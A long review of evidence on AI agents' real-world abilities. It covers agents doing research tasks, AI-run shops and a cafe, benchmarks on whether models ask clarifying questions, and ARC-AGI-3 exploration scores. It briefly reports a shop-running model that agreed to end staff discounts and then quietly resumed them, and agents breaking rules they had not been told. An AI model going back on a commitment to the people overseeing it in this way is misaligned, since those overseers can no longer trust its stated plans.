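OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides more direct evidence from the company's own research staff. It announced that OpenAI had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

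A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. This difference between two kinds of technical work in one company suggests that task length alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

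A METR curve that shows 50% success on 12-hour tasks and 80% on 70-minute tasks predicts about 70% success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents had a much lower success rate on real work, although they were probably stronger than the model the curve describes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference undermines popular forecasts. Naam compared OpenAI's internal results with time horizons extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those from similar data at Google. The best models available on 1 September had an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's work.

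The long time horizons in this comparison are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks that staff hand over cannot be done as described, no agent could reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. Even so, 46% success on tasks of a few hours is hard to reconcile with forecasts that treat benchmark time horizons as a measure of ordinary work.

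### Businesses run by AI agents

Running a shop involves simple tasks, but they continue for months and affect one another. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, first studied this in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had models stock a vending machine, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread a delivery schedule or lost track of an order, then drifted into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the models running out of room for earlier text, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

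Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The model also gave a discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

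Within a year, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Backlund told ABC News that the purpose was to learn how models behave in situations likely to become common (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

#### The San Francisco shop

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The agent in charge, Luna, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to make a profit while spending less than $100,000, according to SFist (2026). Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It had the shop ready for opening day, but had not scheduled anyone to work.

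That was clearly a planning failure, because a shop needs staff before it can open, just as Blocksworld's robot hand must be empty before it can pick up a block. Other problems are harder to classify. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes seemingly random stock, with far too many candles. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large unnecessary orders. A single bad order may be a misjudgement of what customers want, but continuing to order goods that aren't selling is a failure to track progress. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, so it may have misjudged its own prospects.

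The early loss was around $13,000, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Huxiu later put the loss at $62,000 after four months and blamed the poor judgement of Luna, the AI agent, which had left rent unpaid and granted staff leave without thought. In missing the rent, Luna failed to track a regular obligation. It also failed to look ahead when it granted leave without checking who would cover the shift, though that could instead reflect a model's tendency to agree to requests.

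The loss is weak evidence about Luna's ability to plan. Andon Labs, not Luna, had committed to a lease at $7,500 a month, and four months' rent would be $30,000, nearly half of the reported loss if the loss includes rent. The founders had not expected the shop to be lucrative, many new shops lose money at first, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Backlund thought Luna could do each task individually but perhaps lacked a strategic element.

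#### The Stockholm cafe

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account of similar problems at the company's cafe, which was run by an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the cafe had no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona detected that its first plan had failed, but the new plan was no better.

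Fresh tomatoes were also spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones. This solved the spoilage problem, but the cafe needed tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and canned ones don't suit them.

These trials tested only a few models, and stronger ones have since appeared. The trials are still useful for the failures they expose. A benchmark of separate tasks would miss these failures because ordering tomatoes, hiring staff and answering a request for leave are all easy on their own.

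### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capability.

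A plausible reason for such a gap is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the results may take months to appear and people may disagree about them.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides some of the best evidence on this question. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capabilities on verifiable tasks were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that models designed for AI systems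 useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI likewise found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

But performance on open-ended work is improving. A year ago, METR rated evaluations designed by the best models "clearly below the bar". It now rates those designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Models may also fall short in real work partly because they lack context, which would slow down a new employee too.

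There is therefore good evidence for a gap, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Naam's comparison suggests that the gap grew between June and October 2026, but it relies on measuring OpenAI's real work against extrapolations. To establish a trend, evaluators would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and have people grade the results to the same standard. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

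## Do current systems notice missing information and ask or search for it?

Current systems are very good at finding an obscure fact when told to look for it, but much worse at noticing that a request leaves something out. In most tests from 2026, they guessed far more often than they asked.

Suppose a user writes "Book me a trip to the robotics conference in Lisbon" and gives no dates. The agent has to do four things, and it can fail at each:

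1. Notice the gap. An agent that fails here books flights for next Monday because the airline's form required a date.
2. Judge whether filling the gap is worth the effort. An agent may see that it has no return date, guess one and buy a ticket that can't be refunded. It may also make the opposite mistake and hold up the booking to ask about seats when the user doesn't care where they sit.
3. Choose a source or a question. The conference's website gives its dates, but only the user knows whether they want to stay for the weekend. An agent fails here if it looks for the user's plans on the web, or asks "Could you tell me more about your trip?"
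4. Stop when it knows enough. An agent that stops too early copies the dates from last year's page. One that stops too late finds the right dates on the official site and then reads thirty more pages.

Judging whether to fill a gap means estimating the value of information.

### Choosing the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) mainly tests whether a model can choose the right question to ask. Most of its problems lack exactly one fact, and the model picks the question that would supply it from a list. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left. The right question is how many she had at the start. Harder problems include logic puzzles about an imaginary person and Blocksworld problems in which the starting position is only partly known.

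The strongest models chose correctly on more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but the best scores were 50% on logic and 47% on planning. The planning problems offered 46 options on average, so 47% is far better than chance. However, a simple mechanical search ten levels deep correctly answered 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems.

Models that could solve a complete problem often failed to identify what was missing from an incomplete version. Li and colleagues restored the missing facts and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On these problems, accuracy at choosing which question to ask barely changed for the logic puzzles, and the best model reached only 54% on planning. The models date from before April 2025, and their successors are much better at Blocksworld, so the scores are probably out of date.

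### Recognising a gap without mentioning it

A model given a list of possible questions has a hint that something may be missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models behaved with and without a hint on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of them. When the researchers asked the models the questions directly, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Nearly every response contained a direct answer.

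The contrast is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models were also old when the study was done, and GPT-4.1 was among the newest.

### Asking in the middle of a task

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, on 48 practical computer tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. In one version of a line-counting task, for instance, the request named the file but not what to do with it. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

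Based on the averages for each harness, agents asked for information or permission in only about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. Nobody replied, so an agent that stopped to ask usually counted as not finishing. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run containing a request with the same system's average result on the version with complete instructions.

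| Information missing | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if requests had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

The estimates also imply that agents asked in roughly 30% of runs with a missing goal, because a reply can raise the success rate of runs that contain a request to about 76.5%, and the gain was 24.1 points. The same calculation gives only about 4% for runs with missing constraints. Agents get stuck when they don't know what to produce, but they can finish a job without noticing that they have missed a rule.

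Blaming the agents for every rule they broke would be harsh, because the rules had been removed from the request. But they should have asked what was off limits, as a careful contractor would before opening a client's records.

GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth of the five models when the instructions were incomplete. Low rates of asking are partly due to the harness, the software around the model. With the same models running in all four harnesses, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in NullClaw, while the averages for the other three were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

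#### When a colleague can answer

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent should not be able to fill by searching or guessing. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which provides a missing fact only if the question asks about that fact specifically.

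The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, both when it was given all the facts and when it had to ask for them. It also shows the share of gaps that each model filled by asking.

| Model | Database: all facts | Database: must ask | Gaps filled | Coding: all facts | Coding: must ask | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
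| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

On the coding tasks, every model left more than 60% of the information gaps unresolved. Sometimes the models asked questions that were too vague, but often they assumed an answer and carried on. The GPT models in particular tended to start building without looking for gaps.

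The success rates overstate the weakness, because a single unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 60% chance of filling each gap would fill all four in a typical task only 13% of the time. The simulated colleague was also stricter than most real ones. It answered any off-target question with "irrelevant question", whereas a person would probably ask what the agent meant.

Many gaps in a task's information become visible only after work begins. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it filled fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of the information it needs.

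### Why training may discourage questions

Su and Cardie suspect that models don't express their uncertainty because training rewards replies that people rate as helpful. Suppose a rater grades one reply at a time, and half the users who ask who played Annie mean the 1982 film while half mean the 2014 one. A model that guesses is right half the time and scores 0.5 points on average. A model that asks which film the user means scores zero because its reply contains no answer, even though it would have answered correctly every time once the user replied. Ordinary benchmarks discourage abstention in the same way.

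Grading the whole conversation removes this penalty. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, which turns ordinary questions into conversations in which a simulated user reveals only what the model asks for. The grader then marks the final answer against a hidden list of requirements, so asking a good question can raise the model's score.

Instructing a model to ask is not enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, models with such an instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One measures how useful the user's response was:

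gain = log P(right answer, given the response) − log P(right answer, without it)

A response receives a reward of log 3 if it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.75, and zero if it leaves the probability unchanged. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous references and usually acted on an assumption about what was meant, whereas language models sometimes did ask. Some of those ambiguities caused confusion later in the conversation. A human standard for AGI would therefore require a system to ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but not every time something is unclear.

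According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding product, it can keep working on other parts of the job while it waits. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions but holds off on decisions with serious consequences. That would be a good policy, but OpenAI's announcement includes no measurement of how reliably Astra follows it.

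### Asking too much

An agent that asks fifty questions per task may be slower than doing the work by hand. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both the share of gaps they fill (recall) and the share of their questions that are relevant (precision), and combine the two as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and fills four of five gaps, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its score is only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks but 29.9% on coding, where about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

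Extra questions can also make an agent's work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more, partly because the replies added irrelevant or unusable material. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

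### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

An agent can use a search tool to find missing facts, but not to find out what the user meant. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this problem in deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. They began with conversation logs from three junior researchers. Of the 203 queries the users had reworded after seeing an answer, 176 added information, such as a time period, a place or the correct technical term.

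Wen and colleagues then removed this kind of detail from benchmark queries and gave them to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. Their reports covered less of what the user wanted to know, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader would not discover the problem by checking the sources.

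Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the report. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports whose agents had noticed nothing missing. The most likely reason is that agents notice the most serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. Stating an assumption still lets the user see and correct it.

### Finding a hard fact on request

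The best-known test of web search is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote its 1,266 questions. The writer started from the answer, such as a television series, and chose several facts that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant and the child of a long-serving law enforcement officer. Finding the answer may take dozens of searches, though checking it is easy. The writers kept a question only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes and OpenAI's models of the time also failed.

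At first, most systems scored below 10% and the best about 50%. By October 2026, the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed several above 90%:

| System | Set-up | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | June 2026 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Four agents in parallel | July 2026 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | September 2026 | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Openly available model | July 2026 | 91.2% |
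| Claude Opus 5 | One agent | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| AREX-2 | Small open model, up to 1,500 turns | September 2026 | 84.0% |

Developers reported most of these figures themselves, but an outside test supports one of them. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in August, allowing up to 25 rounds of searching.

These scores show that systems can choose sources and persist through a long search. They are weak evidence of whether a system notices a gap, because a BrowseComp question makes it obvious that a fact is missing and that the system should find it. In the Lisbon example, the equivalent of a BrowseComp question would be the instruction "Find the dates of this conference," which the agent that booked next Monday's flights could have followed perfectly.

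### When to search and when to stop

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models search sensibly when some questions can't be answered as asked. Half of its 1,188 questions are answerable. The rest concern things nobody knows, contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or omit something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state). The right response to these unanswerable questions is to point out the problem, ask for clarification or decline to answer.

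Access to search raised the nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other questions, the share of suitable responses fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models did worst on questions with missing context, where that share fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. They tended to search for supporting evidence when only the user could have clarified the question.

OpenAI's o4-mini also searched for too long. As Xie and colleagues raised the limit on its searches from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches and then levelled off, while its responses to unanswerable ones kept getting worse. More reasoning did not help it stop. It handled 60.4% of all questions correctly at low reasoning effort and 60.0% at high effort, but the amount of computing and searching it needed per correct response almost tripled.

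Systems can also search too little. Allabadi and colleagues tested Open Deep Research, a program that sends one query, opens the top result and writes an answer from it. It got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. After they changed it to split each question into parts and keep searching, it got six right. The original program's code determined when the search stopped, so its failures do not show that the model itself judged its information sufficient.

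Newer models may be better than o4-mini at judging when to stop searching, but BrowseComp scores would not reveal this because they measure only how many questions a model answers correctly, and every BrowseComp question has an answer.

#### Trusting what a search returns

Relevant search results can lead a model to overlook ambiguity in a question. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, models gave more right answers but asked even fewer clarifying questions. The passages also made the models more likely to judge a question unambiguous and did not help them recognise ambiguous ones. The models seemed to treat the existence of relevant text as a sign that the question had a clear answer.

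Xie and colleagues likewise found that noisy search results made models' excessive searching worse. Models declined unanswerable questions much more often when the results included evidence that no answer existed. But people seldom publish pages saying that a question, such as who will win the 2030 World Cup, can't be answered, so a model often has to infer this from finding nothing useful.

### Does search hide a poor memory?

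Hendrycks and colleagues think search may hide unreliable recall, and they test narrow abilities separately partly so that a system can't use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. An obvious objection is that people look things up too, and a doctor who checks a dose isn't considered less competent for it.

Xie's results support the objection as it applies to measuring memory. Without search, the small model Llama-3.2-3B answered 43.3% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for o4-mini. With search, Llama answered 64.2% correctly, more than any of the nine models answered from memory. That score alone doesn't show how little Llama remembered.

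The reply is stronger when the question is whether a system can do a job, but the doctor in the comparison has more than access to a reference book. The doctor remembers enough to suspect that two drugs might interact, and so looks it up. A system with poor recall may never run that search. Memory also affects what a system searches for. When Wen and colleagues made queries vaguer, a larger share of the agents' search terms came from neither the query nor the documents they had found, which suggests that the models were drawing on what they had learned in training. Search can replace memory of a particular date much more easily than it can replace the background knowledge that makes someone wonder about the date.

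Search can hide poor self-assessment as well. A system that looks up everything will often be right without judging what it knows, like the repair system that always ran a check. An evaluator could detect this by testing a model without search, then restoring search and seeing whether the model uses it mainly on the questions it got wrong.

### Does uncertainty drive the decision?

A system could ask or search at the right times because it detects its own uncertainty, or because it has learned that certain kinds of request usually need clarification. The best evidence that models use an internal signal of uncertainty comes from studying when they decline to answer. When Kumaran and colleagues artificially lowered the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model declined far more questions. This does not show that the same signal leads a model to search or to ask the user a question.

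The evidence suggests that detecting uncertainty is only weakly linked to asking about it. Su and Cardie's models could often identify an ambiguous question but answered it anyway. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern among the failures in their study, where agents detected a good deal of uncertainty but still made errors. In AM-Bench, changing the harness more than doubled the rate of asking without changing what the models had learned. Habit and instructions therefore seem to influence the decision to ask at least as much as uncertainty does.

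Training can apparently strengthen the link. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for filling gaps in its information with few unnecessary questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database work. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve on its own. It may instead have learned a general habit of asking short, specific questions, which would also carry over. Altering the trained model's confidence directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, would help distinguish these explanations.

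## Can current systems explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules?

The best systems can now work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, if they can keep their reasoning from one move to the next. As recently as June 2026, they could barely play such games. There is much less evidence about settings where the same action can have different results or where nobody has set a goal.

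### Exploration and exploitation

A gambler choosing between two slot machines faces the simplest exploration problem, which statisticians call a two-armed bandit. Suppose the gambler has 100 pulls and knows that machine A pays $1 on 60% of pulls. Machine B pays $1 on either 30% or 80% of pulls, and the gambler thinks both rates are equally likely. Pulling A is exploitation, because it uses what the gambler already knows, and pulling B is exploration. B's expected rate is only 55%, so a gambler who always picks the machine that looks better will never try B.

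Now suppose the gambler tries B a fixed number of times, then stays with whichever machine looks better:

| Trial pulls of B | Expected winnings from 100 pulls |
|---|---|
| 0 | $60.00 |
| 1 | $63.40 |
| 10 | $67.60 |
| 50 | $62.50 |

One trial is too few, because the gambler abandons B after a single loss even though it still has a 22% chance of being the better machine. Fifty trials settle which machine is better but use up half the pulls. With only two pulls in total, trying B isn't worth it.

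### Early results with language models

Language models at first explored too little. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in words, which require repeated choices among options with unknown average rewards. In many runs the model tried the best option a few times, got poor rewards by chance and never chose it again. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only in one set-up, which told it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each option's results instead of the raw history of choices.

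*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found much the same greedy behaviour in Google's small Gemma 2 models. The models could often work out which machine to play under a sensible exploration rule, but then played the one that had paid best so far. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more.

The first sign that longer reasoning might help came from a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), Pan, Xie and Wilson reported that most models discovered fewer elements than human players did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more. Models can also explore too much. In Turn Bench, Qwen3-30B spent about ten turns confirming conclusions it had already reached.

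### Designing experiments

A scientist has to choose which experiment to run as well as how many. One standard for the choice is expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

Suppose one of four switches opens a door, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The uncertainty is 2 bits. Testing one switch removes 0.81 bits on average, because the most likely result is that nothing happens and three candidates remain. Testing two switches together removes exactly 1 bit, so it is the better experiment.

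*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to language models. It has ten simulated environments based on scientific models, from the spread of an infection to the way people discount future rewards, and most return noisy data. The model chooses experiments, receives the results and makes predictions. It also has to explain its findings to a second model, which then makes predictions from the explanation alone. GPT-4o struggled both to choose informative experiments and to find a good theory, and letting it build explicit statistical models did not reliably help. These results apply to models from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since.

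### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests exploration in games whose rules are not explained. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. At launch, the instructions to AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and did not define winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions are no advantage.

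According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test four abilities:

- **Exploration** is obtaining information by acting, since the game volunteers very little.
- **Modelling** is turning observations into a general account that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting** is working out which future states are worth reaching without being told.
- **Planning and execution** is finding a route to the goal and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

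Of the 135 games, ARC Prize published 25, keeps 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its competition. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and relied on ideas that small children have, such as the idea that objects persist and bounce. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

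The designers also had to stop programs from winning by luck. StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise acted largely at random, won a preview competition in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. For the full benchmark, ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 attempts, though it was somewhat more lenient with the introductory levels.

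#### The human testers

About 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. None of them had seen the games before, and they had one attempt at each.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games because it kept a game only if at least two people, out of roughly ten, completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten testers completed the easiest one, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Across all the public games, testers completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, so a typical person who tries one of these games does not finish it.

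### The score

An agent could eventually solve many games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the testers who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If the number of testers is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. A level the agent does not complete scores zero.

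Suppose five testers completed level 4 of a six-level game, in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. An agent that needs 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, and one that needs 40 scores 0.25. An agent that needs 10 would score 4, but the score is capped at 1.15. Restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), but thinking does not, however long it takes.

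The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 1.32. This seems to be a mistake, since the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the agent with 0.64 on level 4 earns 4 × 0.64/21, or 12.2 percentage points out of a possible 19. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails only the last level gets at most 15/21, or 71.4%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

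ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level, but the formula doesn't strictly require this. If an agent earns 1.15 on five of the six levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on level 3, its weighted average is (18 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.25)/21 = 1.02, and it still scores 100%.

The "human median" baseline is also more demanding than a median of all testers would be, because it excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

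### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's *Results* and its posts on individual models give the following scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models. The provider adapter uses a company's own features for managing long conversations.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | 0.50% | Standard |
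| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, new prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |

The information about which harness produced the last figure comes from press coverage of ARC Prize's annual results in December. ARC Prize also changed the standard harness slightly when it tested Opus 4.8. The new prompt invited models more clearly to leave notes for their next turn, and ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000 (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The clearer prompt may account for a small part of the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%, but it can hardly account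 for most of it.

By November, the leading models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, but many smaller models were still close to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model 5.81% and Mercury 3 Preview 0.17%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which provides all the examples needed to find the rule. But it scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to produce its own examples by acting.

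ARC Prize's official list does not give the harness for these models, so part of the gap between them and the leaders may come from the set-up. An offline system that Tufa Labs entered in ARC Prize's competition supports this possibility, having scored 72.56% on the competition's games in December. However, Tufa built its system for these games, while the small models on the official list were tested on them without special preparation.

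### Why the models of early 2026 failed

In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did without using it to work out how the game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus had identified that one key rotated the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two actions into a method for copying the pattern.

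Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

The third failure was winning a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error did no harm there, but on the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places, Opus built another false rule on it and never recovered. Success had reinforced a wrong theory, which is a failure of self-assessment as much as of exploration.

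Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but kept reconsidering. In a game based on mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

ARC Prize used AI coding tools to find these patterns and had a person check them. For GPT-5.5, it also needed a special mode because the model did not normally return its reasoning. The descriptions are therefore better evidence of what kinds of mistakes occurred than of how often each occurred.

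#### Forgetting between moves

In July, OpenAI proposed a different explanation for some of these failures. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

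OpenAI ran Sol again, this time keeping its private reasoning and replacing the deletion of old material with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

This makes GPT-5.5's indecision look less like a flaw in its reasoning, because a player who forgot every argument after each move would also keep reopening settled questions. But OpenAI did not report rerunning GPT-5.5, and forgetting does not explain why Opus stuck so firmly to false theories. Even with its memory restored, Sol still scored below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester.

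### How GPT-6 Astra played

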